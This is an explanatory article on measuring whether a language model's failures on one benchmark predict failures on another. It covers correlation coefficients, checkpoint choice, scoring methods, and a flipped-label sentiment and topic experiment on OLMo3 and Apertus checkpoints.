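# Cross-dataset correlation: testing whether a language model's failures on one benchmark predict its failures on another

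## What a correlation between two datasets measures

Cross-dataset correlation measures how strongly a language model's failures on one dataset go together with its failures on another. For example, SST-2 is a collection of short snippets from film reviews, and IMDB is a collection of much longer reviews. The task in both is to decide whether the writer is being positive or negative. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested whether successive versions of the same model that fail on SST-2 also fail on IMDB. They found a correlation of 0.43, on a scale from −1 through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1.

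A model can label a film review correctly in more than one way. It may work out whether the reviewer liked the film, or it may react to words such as "happy" and "sad", which give the right answer most of the time without any grasp of the review as a whole. Both methods score well on ordinary reviews, so a single accuracy figure can't distinguish them. Comparing failures across two datasets is more informative. If a model uses one general ability to judge sentiment, it should fail on both datasets when that ability breaks down, whereas there is no particular reason for a model that relies on the wording of each dataset to fail on both together.

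### Checkpoints, prompts and concepts

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). During training, developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, and anyone who has a checkpoint can run and test it as a separate model. Neighbouring checkpoints can behave very differently. On one arithmetic test, Wen and colleagues recorded 81% accuracy for the open model OLMo3-32B after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. They call such sudden switches between pattern-matching and generalisation "mode-hopping".

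*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses "benchmark" to mean a dataset paired with a scoring metric. Under this definition, scoring the same thousand reviews with a different metric makes a different benchmark, which may correlate differently with other benchmarks.

To test a checkpoint on reviews, a researcher can write a prompt with several labeled reviews followed by an unlabeled one for the model to label. The parameters stay fixed, so anything the model learns about the task during the test must come from the examples in the prompt. This is called in-context learning. We learn little from this test with ordinary labels, because nearly all the checkpoints do well. Wen and colleagues, in the web version of *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, give a range of 80% to 100% across their sentiment and topic datasets. They therefore swap the labels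 in the prompt. "A great movie" is labeled Negative and "terrible film" Positive, so the model should label "a smile on your face" Negative.

To reach that answer the model has to see that the phrase is favourable, and also see from the examples that favourable phrases now get the label Negative. Sentiment here is the latent concept, the underlying property that the dataset requires the model to use. A surface pattern is a feature of wording, length or format that suggests an answer without the concept. The word "smile" is one: in ordinary text it goes with the label Positive, and a model that follows this memorised association gets the flipped-label test wrong. (A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept, though. It might judge the phrase perfectly well and then stick to the usual label.)

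### The score matrix

The diagnostic starts with a score matrix, a table with one row per checkpoint of a model, one column per dataset and a score in each cell. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a model (train it further on a small task-specific dataset) and test it at several checkpoints on several test sets. This yields one vector of scores per test set, which corresponds to a column of the matrix. The rows can also be different models, as in the scores Desai and colleagues collected from 53 models on 56 benchmarks.

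A cross-dataset correlation measures how closely two columns of this table move together from row to row, or whether checkpoints that do better on one dataset tend to do better on the other. The rows can be in any order, but both scores in a row must come from the same checkpoint. Each cell summarizes hundreds or thousands of answers, so the correlation doesn't show which reviews a checkpoint got wrong, and two datasets can correlate perfectly even if they have no difficult sentences in common.

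Here is an invented example with six checkpoints and two datasets, A and B. The ranks run from 1 for the lowest score to 6 for the highest.

| Checkpoint | Score on A | Score on B | Rank on A | Rank on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 3 | 2 |

The columns obviously go together. How strongly depends on the coefficient, and three are in common use.

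### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Pearson's coefficient works on the scores themselves. Take the score of checkpoint $i$ on the first dataset, subtract the mean of that column, and call the result $u_i$. Let $v_i$ be the same distance from the mean on the second dataset. Then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\left(\sum_i u_i^2\right)\left(\sum_i v_i^2\right)}}$$

Each checkpoint contributes the product of its scores' differences from the two dataset means. The product is positive when the checkpoint is above average on both datasets or below average on both, and negative when it is above on one and below on the other. In the example, the means are 0.587 and 0.525, and all six products are positive and add up to 0.186. Dividing this sum by the denominator, 0.207, gives a correlation of 0.90.

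More than a third of that 0.186 comes from checkpoint 2, which did badly on both. Rows far from the mean typically contribute the most to a Pearson correlation. *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed* simulates this by adding one outlying point to 100 observations of two unrelated variables, which have an observed Pearson correlation of 0.1. The coefficient rises as the point moves further out. One collapsed checkpoint could inflate the correlation in a score matrix in the same way.

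Pearson correlation also measures only how close the relationship is to a straight line. In *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*, a paper on comparing medical measurements, Rudvik and Månsson (2018) plot two variables that always rise together but have a Pearson correlation of 0.78 because their relationship is curved. The relationship between accuracy scores on two datasets can curve in the same way when scores are close to the ceiling on one and still have room to improve on the other.

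Spearman's coefficient avoids both problems to a large extent by replacing every score with its rank and then applying Pearson's formula to the ranks. When no two checkpoints tie, the formula simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of checkpoint $i$ and $n$ is the number of checkpoints. In the example checkpoints 1, 4, 5 and 6 each differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4, and $\rho = 1 - 24/210 = 0.89$.

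Spearman depends only on the order of the scores. If checkpoint 1 had scored 0.99 on B instead of 0.70, it would still be the best on B, so Spearman would stay at 0.89, but Pearson would drop from 0.90 to 0.75. In the simulation in *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed*, Spearman is also robust to one outlier, but 100 outliers inflate both coefficients. A long run of early checkpoints that fail at everything could realistically produce that many.

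Kendall's coefficient counts pairs of checkpoints. A pair is concordant if the checkpoint with the higher score on A also has the higher score on B, and discordant if the order reverses. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Six checkpoints make 15 pairs. Two of these are discordant (1 with 5, and 4 with 6) and 13 are concordant, so $\tau = 11/15 = 0.73$.

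Kendall's 0.73 and Spearman's 0.89 come from the same data, so the lower value does not mean a weaker relationship. Kendall tends to give less extreme values than Spearman, as *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies* points out. It is also easier to interpret. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, note that the share of wrongly ordered pairs is $(1-\tau)/2$, here 2 in 15. *Signal and Noise* (2025) uses the share of pairs that agree, which it calls "decision accuracy". If 80% of pairs agree, $\tau$ is 0.6.

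The formula above counts tied pairs in the denominator, which pulls $\tau$ towards zero. *MedGUIDE* (2025), a benchmark of clinical decision-making, instead divides by $C+D$, which leaves ties out. The two versions can give very different values when many pairs are tied, such as when ten checkpoints all score 0%.

The best coefficient depends on what one wants to detect. *Ties Matter* (2023), which deals with metrics for machine translation, compares a noisy, roughly linear relationship with a curved one in which the order is perfect. Pearson is much higher for the first, Kendall is much higher for the second, and Spearman is a compromise. The paper recommends reporting both Pearson and Kendall when linear correspondence and correct ranking both matter. That seems right for checkpoints too. Boglioni and colleagues choose Pearson to see whether scores improve together linearly. A fall from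 81% to 0% should surely count for more than a fall from 81% to 79%. But if Pearson is high and a rank coefficient is low, a few extreme rows may be producing the result. Desai and colleagues use Spearman for their 53 quite different models.

### Correlation and level

None of the three coefficients depends on how high the scores are. Pearson's formula subtracts each column's mean, and ranks contain no information about the mean.

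If four checkpoints score 88, 92, 88 and 92% on one dataset and 88, 88, 92 and 92% on another, both averages are 90%, but the correlation is zero. The averages show that the model does equally well on both datasets, but these numbers provide no evidence that it does so by the same means.

If four checkpoints score 92, 60, 85 and 70% on one dataset and 52, 20, 45 and 30% on the other, the correlation is 1, even though every checkpoint scores 40 points lower on the second dataset. A difference in scale doesn't affect the correlation either. *MedGUIDE* gives the example of two benchmarks where every 10-point gain on one corresponds to an 8-point gain on the other, which is also a perfect linear relationship.

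Statisticians who care about level can use the concordance correlation coefficient, which adds the squared gap between the two means to its denominator. For the pair of columns 40 points apart, it is 0.16. Level matters in medicine because two instruments with highly correlated readings may still not be interchangeable. *Reliability Associated with the Measurement of Continuous Variables in Veterinary Medicine* argues against using correlation to measure reliability for this reason. For comparing a model's failures across datasets, ignoring level is mostly an advantage. Long reviews may be harder than short ones, and that should not count against the idea that a model handles both in the same way. Rudvik and Månsson similarly hold that when two measures use different scales, a constant gap between them is no problem, but a gap that varies over the range could be.

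Correlation requires variation in the scores. If every checkpoint gets the same score on a dataset, the denominator of Pearson's formula is zero and the coefficient is undefined. If the scores differ by only a point or two, the coefficient is defined but based on very little variation, and Rudvik and Månsson warn that a wider range of measurements will generally give a higher correlation. Flipped labels help because they turn a column of uniformly good scores into one with both successes and failures.

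### From shared failures to a shared mechanism

Researchers use the correlation to infer how the model works internally. Suppose that SST-2 and IMDB both require sentiment, and that a checkpoint passes the flipped-label test when it identifies a review's sentiment and applies the swapped labels. If one mechanism handles both short and long reviews, a checkpoint will pass on both datasets when that mechanism works and fail on both when it doesn't, so the scores will correlate. Researchers then reason in the opposite direction, from scores to mechanism. Failures on both datasets suggest a shared mechanism, while failures on only one suggest that the model treats as two tasks what a person would regard as one.

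The reverse inference, from a correlation to a shared concept, is weaker. *Benchmark^2* (2026) tabulates the scores of a set of models and the Kendall correlations between benchmarks. OlympiadBench and OmniMath, both collections of hard competition mathematics, correlate at 0.99, as one would hope. But AIME 2024, also competition mathematics, correlates at only about 0.62 to 0.71 with the other mathematical benchmarks, which *Benchmark^2* attributes to its level of difficulty. IFEval, a test of whether models follow explicit instructions, correlates at 0.80 with EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. IFEval and EQ-Bench seem unlikely to have more of a concept in common than AIME has with other mathematics problems, so something besides a shared concept must be contributing to these figures.

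Researchers need to rule out three other explanations before treating a correlation as evidence about mechanism. First, scores contain random error because they depend on a limited number of questions and a particular choice of examples in the prompt. This noise can hide a real relationship or, when there are few checkpoints, produce an apparent one. Second, a common cause, such as general progress in training, can raise scores on many datasets at once, even if the model handles each one differently. Third, the datasets may share a test format. Scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks, for example, may rise and fall together because some models are better at multiple choice.

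## Setting up the scores: which checkpoints or models, and which metric

A researcher can weaken some of these rival explanations by choosing the rows and the score carefully before computing any correlation. For example, if every row is a checkpoint of the same model, differences in model size can't explain why two columns are correlated.

### Choosing the rows

The rows are usually one of four things: checkpoints from pre-training (the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text), checkpoints from fine-tuning, runs of the same training recipe with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in training), or finished models from many developers.

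| Rows | What stays the same | What varies | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of one pre-training run | Architecture, size, starting parameters | Amount of training, most recent data | When this model fails on A, does it also fail on B? |
| Checkpoints of one fine-tuning run | The pre-trained model, the fine-tuning examples | Number of fine-tuning steps | As the model learns a task, do A and B improve together? |
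| Repeated runs with different seeds | Architecture, size, source of text | Starting parameters, order of the text | Do accidents of training affect A and B together? |
| Finished models | The tests | Nearly everything else | Are models that are good at A also good at B? |

Wen and colleagues use pre-training checkpoints of OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). Checkpoints are the natural choice for studying shared failures because each correlation describes a single model's training history. The drawback is that a second run of the same recipe might have a different history.

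Boglioni and colleagues use fine-tuning checkpoints to avoid a problem with earlier work by Sun and colleagues (2023), who fine-tuned several pre-trained models and compared how different test sets ranked them. If the bigger models do better on every test set, the rankings will match even if the test sets have nothing more specific in common. Checkpoints from one fine-tuning run all have the same size and pre-trained model, but there may not be many of them. For example, cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, a public set of checkpoints from the first 100 steps of a fine-tuning run, has five, which is too few for a correlation to mean much.

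*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the main public resource for repeated runs. It provides 45 new models, trained with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the original run, that makes ten runs per size, each with 154 checkpoints. It seems more useful to compute a separate correlation across each run's checkpoints than to take each run's final checkpoint as a row, which gives only ten rows per size. Comparing the ten correlations at each size then shows how much a result from a single run depends on chance.

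The random seed affects some measurements more than others. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the multiple-choice answers of models that differ only in their seed, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. It settled at about 0.5. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found much closer agreement in the probabilities that models assign to individual words. They trained three architectures with six seeds each and saved 73 checkpoints per run, 1,314 in all. From step 80 onwards, the word probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more, even between architectures. The two studies use different models and tests, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that models can assign very similar probabilities to words and still differ on which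 questions they get right.

Both collections contain only small models, which limits their use here. On IMDB with flipped labels, Wen and colleagues' smaller models never scored above 50%, even though they have billions of parameters. A model with 410 million parameters would probably fail at every checkpoint, leaving almost no variation to correlate.

Scores from finished models are the easiest to obtain. The technical report *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) collected 23,000 benchmark scores from 70 models and grouped benchmarks that rank the models similarly, on the assumption that they measure similar things. It then moved a few tasks by hand so that each group had a single test format. This is a sensible way to get stable averages for training decisions, which was the report's purpose, but it is weak evidence about the mechanism behind failures because the models also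 differ in general ability.

### Which models have public checkpoints

Very few large models have a usable series of pre-training checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues released all of their OLMo3 checkpoints. Wen and colleagues count "hundreds" for OLMo3 and "40+" for Apertus. If the Apertus checkpoints are evenly spaced over its 15 trillion training tokens, they are more than 300 billion tokens apart. OLMo3-32B's collapse on the arithmetic test began and ended within 40 billion tokens, so a similar episode in Apertus could easily fall between two checkpoints. Repeated runs of larger models are even rarer. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but the checkpoints never became public.

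Most other open models are only "open-weight", meaning the developer publishes the finished parameters but not the training data or intermediate checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B doesn't even have a public base model (the version before fine-tuning). Developers of closed models keep even the finished parameters private, so outsiders have no checkpoints to load.

An outsider can include a closed frontier model only as a single row in a table of finished models, and only its developer can use the within-run version of the diagnostic. The evidence on mode-hopping therefore comes from models of up to 70 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether it applies to the strongest current models.

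### Which checkpoints to include

After general pre-training, developers often continue training on different data. OLMo3-32B was trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens in general pre-training, then on 100 billion tokens of "mid-training" data chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and then on 100 billion more to extend the length of text it can handle. Wen and colleagues exclude both later stages. They argue that every checkpoint from general pre-training has learned from randomly shuffled data from the same distribution, so a deliberate change of data can't explain a sudden change in behaviour.

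The exclusion matters even more for correlations. Ettinger and colleagues save question-and-answer examples for the later stages, partly because such data has an outsized effect on benchmark results. If scores on many datasets jump at the start of mid-training, checkpoints from before and after the jump will form two clusters, and nearly every pair of datasets will correlate. OLMo3 checkpoints are easy to filter because their names begin with "stage1" for pre-training, "stage2" for mid-training and "stage3" for the long-context stage, according to Ai2's download page for the model, *Olmo 3 1125 32B*.

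*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes five data mixtures within the pre-training run itself. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the mixture changes after 5, 9, 12 and 13.5 trillion tokens, with more mathematics and code in the later mixtures. The last one adds instructions and worked tasks, just as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) starts to fall. So excluding later stages doesn't give Apertus the uniform data that Wen and colleagues rely on. One could correlate only checkpoints from the same mixture, but the longest mixture covers a third of the run, or about 13 checkpoints if they are evenly spaced. At a minimum, I would check whether the result holds without the checkpoints after 13.5 trillion tokens.

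OLMo3 isn't a perfectly controlled experiment either, because although its data comes from one mixture, its learning rate falls to about a tenth of its peak over the run. In Apertus, the learning rate stays constant for most of the run while the data changes.

The earliest checkpoints can also be a problem. Each PolyPythias run has 11 checkpoints from before step 1,000, and van der Wal and colleagues report that the models' answers are random until around that step. The scores in those 11 rows therefore mostly reflect guessing. It is best to choose the first checkpoint to include before looking at the correlations, because dropping rows afterwards makes it easy to pick the result you want.

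### Accuracy or probability

The simplest way to score a checkpoint is to let it write an answer and check whether the answer is right, but this also tests whether the checkpoint follows the answer format. A pre-trained model may respond to a review with "This one is unfavourable", or continue with another review of its own, and a program that looks for the word "Negative" would count both as failures. Worse, a checkpoint that is bad at following the format will be bad at it on every dataset, which produces a correlation that has nothing to do with sentiment.

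Wen and colleagues avoid this by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers. They give the model the prompt up to the point where the label belongs and read off the probabilities it assigns to "Positive" and "Negative", so the model doesn't have to write anything. They use this method for all their prompting tests except the questions about historical figures, which have no predefined wrong answer.

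These probabilities yield two kinds of score. Hard accuracy is the share of test items on which the correct answer gets the higher probability. The soft score is the average gap between the two probabilities over all $m$ items:

$$\text{soft score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[P_j(\text{correct}) - P_j(\text{incorrect})\right]$$

It runs from −1 to 1. On the flipped-label test, a checkpoint that confidently gives the usual label scores close to −1.

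The two can look very different. In this invented example, all the items in a dataset behave alike and the probabilities of the two labels sum to one. The model gradually assigns more probability to the correct answer, but always slightly less on dataset B than on dataset A.

| Checkpoint | P(correct) on A | Accuracy on A | P(correct) on B | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0% | 0.32 | 0% |
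| 2 | 0.44 | 0% | 0.36 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0% | 0.40 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.52 | 100% | 0.44 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 100% | 0.48 | 0% |
| 6 | 0.60 | 100% | 0.52 | 100% |

Between checkpoints 3 and 4 the soft score on A moves from −0.04 to 0.04, while accuracy goes from 0% to 100%. The Pearson correlation between A and B is 1 for the soft scores and only 0.45 for the accuracies. (Real items differ in difficulty, so accuracy would normally climb over several checkpoints.)

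Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued that some apparently sudden abilities of language models are artefacts of this kind. Wen and colleagues therefore plotted their results with soft scores as well, and the hops remained. This is good evidence that mode-hopping isn't just an effect of the threshold, but it doesn't show how much the threshold affects the correlations. Wen and colleagues' main results use hard accuracy, so the correlation of 0.43 between SST-2 and IMDB was presumably calculated from hard accuracies. Soft scores could give a higher or lower correlation.

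One drawback of soft scores is that they depend on confidence, so two checkpoints that get every item right can score differently. They can also depend on how well a checkpoint follows the answer format. If a checkpoint gives 2% to the correct label, 1% to the incorrect one and the rest to other words, hard accuracy counts it as correct, but its soft score, the gap between the two probabilities, is only 0.01. Dividing the gap by the sum of the two probabilities fixes this. I think it is best to report both kinds of score and to be suspicious of a correlation that appears in only one.

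For models too small to beat chance, Ettinger and colleagues use another continuous measure, bits-per-byte. It takes the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability and divides it by the answer's length in bytes, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. But it ignores the incorrect answer, so it isn't a good substitute in the flipped-label test, where a checkpoint that assigns more probability to both labels would appear to improve.

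When a task has only two possible answers, a model's score can change because its default answer changes, which has little to do with whether it understands the questions. Ettinger and colleagues dropped BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, because models tended to switch between predicting the more common and the less common answer. On a balanced dataset, always giving the same label yields 50% accuracy, so this could explain a score near 50% on the flipped-label test but not one near 0%. The share of items that receive each label will show whether the model is defaulting to one answer.

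### Building the prompt

The number of labeled examples in the prompt affects how clearly it conveys the task, especially when the labels are flipped. Wen and colleagues use 64 examples for SST-2 but 24 for IMDB, probably because IMDB reviews are much longer. The two columns therefore differ in the amount of evidence for the flip as well as in review length. Running SST-2 with 24 examples too would test whether the number of examples matters.

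The choice of examples also matters. Wen and colleagues draw them four times with different random seeds and average the results. (These seeds affect only the prompt and are unrelated to the training seeds of PolyPythias.) It makes sense to use the same four draws for every checkpoint. Otherwise one checkpoint may do worse than its neighbour just because it got less helpful examples.

Most of the flipped-label datasets have 1,000 test items, but Poem Sentiment has only 232, so its scores will be noisier. Ettinger and colleagues measured the noise in their own benchmarks, then switched from 1,000-item subsets to full test sets where they could. Sampling more answers to the same question doesn't replace adding questions. For each historical figure, Wen and colleagues sample 200 answers to each of five questions, so their 1,000 answers cover only five questions.

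Details like these change easily between versions of a study. The web version of Wen and colleagues' work mentions 1,000 variants of each trick arithmetic puzzle, and the paper 200. Anyone who wants others to be able to check a correlation should record:

- the exact name of each checkpoint, with its token count, training stage and data mixture
- the training seed, if there are several runs
- the rule for leaving checkpoints out, and when it was chosen
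- the version of each dataset, the number of test items and the balance of labels
- the full wording of the prompt, the answer strings, and the number, order and random seeds of the examples
- the probability of every answer on every item, from which one can later compute any of these scores

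## Sentiment against topic: the flipped-label experiment

Wen and colleagues ran the flipped-label test on eight datasets, some about sentiment and some about topic. Pairs of datasets that share a concept can therefore be compared with pairs that have little in common except the flipped labels.

### What the flip separates

In one SST-2 prompt, the phrase "well-made entertainment" is labeled Negative, and so is a longer phrase containing "hugely enjoyable". The prompt ends with an unlabeled phrase, "style and mystification", which should now be labeled Negative too.

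A model could choose its label in at least four ways:

| How the model chooses | Ordinary labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts to a word such as "enjoyable" and gives its usual label | Usually right | Usually wrong |
| Judges the sentiment of the whole text and gives the usual label | Right | Wrong |
| Judges the sentiment of the whole text and swaps the label | Right | Right |
| Learns from the prompt which label now goes with words such as "enjoyable" | Usually right | Usually right |

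All four methods do well with ordinary labels. Flipped labels distinguish the first two methods, which rely on labels memorised in training, from the last two, which take the labels from the prompt.

They don't separate the third method from the fourth, though. A model that has only learned that favourable words now go with Negative will pass most of the time without judging any review as a whole. So a checkpoint that passes on both SST-2 and IMDB may be using a concept of sentiment or the vocabulary that film reviewers share.

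Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, had already run this kind of test on finished models. They flipped a growing share of the labels in the prompt but kept the true labels for scoring, so a model that follows the flip perfectly scores 0% in their study and 100% in Wen and colleagues' study. With every label flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, averaged over the datasets, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it followed the flipped labels 77.5% of the time. The accuracy of the GPT-3 models, the largest of which probably has 175 billion parameters, fell only to about 50%.

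Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override memorised labels emerges with scale. Larger models do follow flipped labels more often, but the checkpoint results show that a large model can acquire the ability, lose it and acquire it again within a single training run.

The 2023 study also includes a variant with the labels "Foo" and "Bar". These have no usual meaning in a film review, so the model has to learn them from the prompt but has nothing to override. Running this variant on the checkpoints that fail with flipped labels would help explain their failures. If a checkpoint passes with Foo and Bar, it can learn from examples, so its failure with flipped labels must come from the labels' usual meanings. A checkpoint that fails both tests has a more general problem with learning from examples.

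### The eight datasets

| Dataset | Texts | Labels swapped | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Phrases from film reviews | Positive, Negative | 64 |
| IMDB | Long film reviews | Positive, Negative | 24 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Sentences from film reviews | Positive, Negative | 64 |
| Poem Sentiment | Lines of verse | Positive, Negative | 64 |
| Yahoo (health, computers) | Questions from the public | Health, Computers | 64 |
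| Yahoo (business, science) | Questions from the public | Business, Science | 64 |
| Emotion (joy, sadness) | Tweets | Joy, Sadness | 100 |
| Emotion (anger, joy) | Short personal statements | Anger, Joy | 100 |

The first four datasets clearly test sentiment, and the two Yahoo datasets clearly test topic. In the Yahoo prompts, a question about where to find an oxygen bar gets the label Computers, and one about a Toshiba laptop gets Health.

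The two Emotion datasets are harder to classify. Wen and colleagues describe all eight datasets as sentiment or topic datasets without saying which group these two belong to. They seem closer to sentiment, because each pairs a pleasant emotion with an unpleasant one, so a model could pass by telling favourable texts from unfavourable ones and swapping the labels. But their labels differ from those of the four sentiment datasets, and their texts aren't reviews.

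There is slight evidence that they also behave differently. In a separate analysis, Wen and colleagues used measurements of the model's internal activity to try to predict how well checkpoints generalise. They found Emotion and Yahoo consistently hard to predict, but this might only be because those scores are noisier.

### Mode-hopping and its controls

The clearest example of mode-hopping is another test in the same suite, called "answer+1". The prompt contains 32 easy sums whose correct answers run in order from 1 to 32, followed by a question such as 68 − 62. A model answers 6 if it does the arithmetic and 33 if it continues the series.

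This is the arithmetic test on which OLMo3-32B fell from 81% to 0% and then recovered. The score compares only these two answers, so 0% means the model ranked the answer that continues the series above the correct sum on practically all of the 494 test questions, even though it had done most of the sums correctly 20 billion tokens earlier. Bad luck with individual questions seems unlikely to cause this.

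The flipped-label scores also rise and fall throughout training. Wen and colleagues checked several ordinary explanations for these swings.

One possible explanation for the hops is that all scores fluctuate this much. To test this, the researchers scored the same models on ten common datasets covering sentiment, topic, mathematical word problems and general knowledge, again by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers. The curves were smooth, so the models don't break down in general and the scoring method doesn't produce hops by itself.

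The smooth curve is weaker evidence that the models use a stable method on ordinary reviews, because one would expect it whether or not a model switches methods. As the table of four methods shows, a model can switch from judging sentiment to reacting to words and still label most ordinary reviews correctly. The choice of examples may also matter more when the labels are flipped, so smooth scores on ordinary reviews can't rule out noise from that choice. Repeating each test with four random draws of examples is a more direct check.

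Another possible explanation is that training is unstable from one step to the next. Wen and colleagues tested this by taking a checkpoint and the saved state of its optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and training for one more step on randomly chosen text. The probabilities on the test suite barely changed, even at a learning rate of 0.01, which they describe as large. A single unlucky step therefore doesn't explain why a checkpoint fails. But many steps separate two saved checkpoints, and the experiment doesn't show how changes build up over those steps.

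They also averaged the parameters of five consecutive checkpoints, which should cancel out fluctuations around a stable solution. The averaged models hopped less but still hopped. The models had seen 9 to 90 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends, so they were not undertrained by this standard guide to how much text a model of a given size needs.

Earlier work has found broadly similar sudden changes. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* found that a model's loss (its prediction error) on an individual text can suddenly rise or fall while its average loss over the whole body of text falls smoothly.

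Wen and colleagues favour the explanation that a model learns simple patterns early in training and more general methods later, and that the two compete for limited space in the same parameters. On this view, the text in each stretch of training determines which one prevails. In a small experiment on the answer+1 test, they continued training one OLMo3-32B checkpoint on three different selections of text. The hops continued with random text, but the model settled into the intended behaviour when the text was chosen to encourage either pattern-matching or generalisation.

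So the choice of text influences the hops, at least on this test. The experiment provides less support for the idea of limited capacity, since it varied the text and not the capacity available. If recent text is what matters, failures on two sentiment datasets might not coincide. A stretch of training might strengthen the habits that affect long reviews without changing those that affect short phrases.

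### How strongly the datasets correlate

The main figures are these:

| Pair of datasets | Correlation |
|---|---|
| SST-2 and IMDB | 0.43 |
| Two sentiment datasets | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| A sentiment dataset and a topic dataset | Below 0.1 |

These correlations are easier to interpret if we assume that every checkpoint either passes or fails each dataset, and that half of them pass each one. Two unrelated datasets would then give the same result for 50% of checkpoints. With a correlation of $r$, the share is $(1+r)/2$, which is 55% for a correlation of 0.1, about 72% for 0.43, and 80% for 0.6. Knowing whether a checkpoint passed on SST-2 would help in guessing its result on IMDB, but the guess would still be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

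Wen and colleagues don't name the correlation coefficient, give a confidence interval, or say which model produced the 0.43. The choice of model could make a considerable difference, since the average correlation between dataset pairs within each test is usually low but is higher for the larger models. Part of that gap may come from small models failing nearly everywhere, which leaves little variation to correlate.

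The low average on the flipped-label test is also partly a result of the choice of datasets. Eight datasets make 28 pairs. Only 6 of these pair two of the four datasets labeled Positive and Negative, while at least 8 pair sentiment with topic, and all of those correlate at below 0.1. An average over all 28 would be low even if every sentiment pair correlated strongly. The separate figures for each kind of pair are more useful. (Even with low averages, Wen and colleagues could find a few checkpoints that did consistently well or consistently badly across the suite.)

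I think the near-zero correlation between sentiment and topic is the most informative of these results. All eight datasets require the model to replace a familiar label with a new one from the prompt. If a general ability to do this came and went during training, sentiment and topic scores would rise and fall together, but they hardly do. Steady progress over the run would also make sentiment and topic correlate, because all the scores would trend upward. Neither explanation can therefore account for much of the 0.4 to 0.6 correlations between sentiment datasets.

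This argument depends on the topic scores varying enough to correlate with anything. If a model nearly always failed on the Yahoo datasets, or if its scores there were mostly noise, the correlation would be close to zero whatever the mechanism. A high correlation between the two Yahoo datasets would show that topic scores contain a signal that can correlate with scores on other datasets.

It is less clear that the sentiment datasets correlate because they share the concept of sentiment. All four also use the labels Positive and Negative, and three consist of film reviews. The Yahoo datasets differ from them in concept, labels and type of text. If the model's association between the word "Positive" and favourable texts grew stronger and weaker during training, it would affect all four sentiment datasets but not the Yahoo ones, which is the pattern Wen and colleagues found.

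The Emotion datasets could help separate these possibilities. If scores on joy and sadness correlate with SST-2 scores about as strongly as IMDB scores do, neither the labels nor the film reviews can be essential, and a shared concept becomes much more plausible. If the correlation is close to zero, the labels and the type of text become the leading explanations. Poem Sentiment provides a similar comparison, since old-fashioned verse shares few stock phrases with film reviews. If the range of 0.4 to 0.6 includes the pairs with Poem Sentiment, the correlation between poems and reviews is better evidence for a shared concept than the one between SST-2 and IMDB, although the poems still have the same two labels as the reviews.

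### Why SST-2 and IMDB correlate only moderately

Wen and colleagues conjecture that SST-2 and IMDB share a concept but differ in their surface patterns. IMDB reviews are much longer, so they contain more words such as "happy" and "sad", and each of these words makes the model more likely to give the usual label. In support, they point out that models revert to memorised labels more often on IMDB than on SST-2.

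The conjecture is plausible, but this evidence is about the level of the scores, and a correlation doesn't depend on their level. The extra words can explain a correlation of 0.43 only if they affect some checkpoints more than others.

There is a simple way for this to happen without any difference in mechanism. Suppose a model has one ability to follow flipped labels on reviews, which grows stronger and weaker during training, and that IMDB requires more of it than SST-2 does. When the ability is strong, the checkpoint passes both. When it is weak, the checkpoint fails both. In between, it passes only SST-2. Here are invented results for ten checkpoints:

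| | Passes IMDB | Fails IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Passes SST-2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fails SST-2 | 0 | 3 |

The Pearson correlation in this table is also 0.43. One mechanism controls both datasets, but the correlation is only moderate because 70% of checkpoints pass SST-2 and 30% pass IMDB. With those pass rates, 0.43 is the highest correlation the ten checkpoints could give. Real accuracies can fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, so the limit will be less strict, but the effect will be similar whenever most scores are near 0% or 100%.

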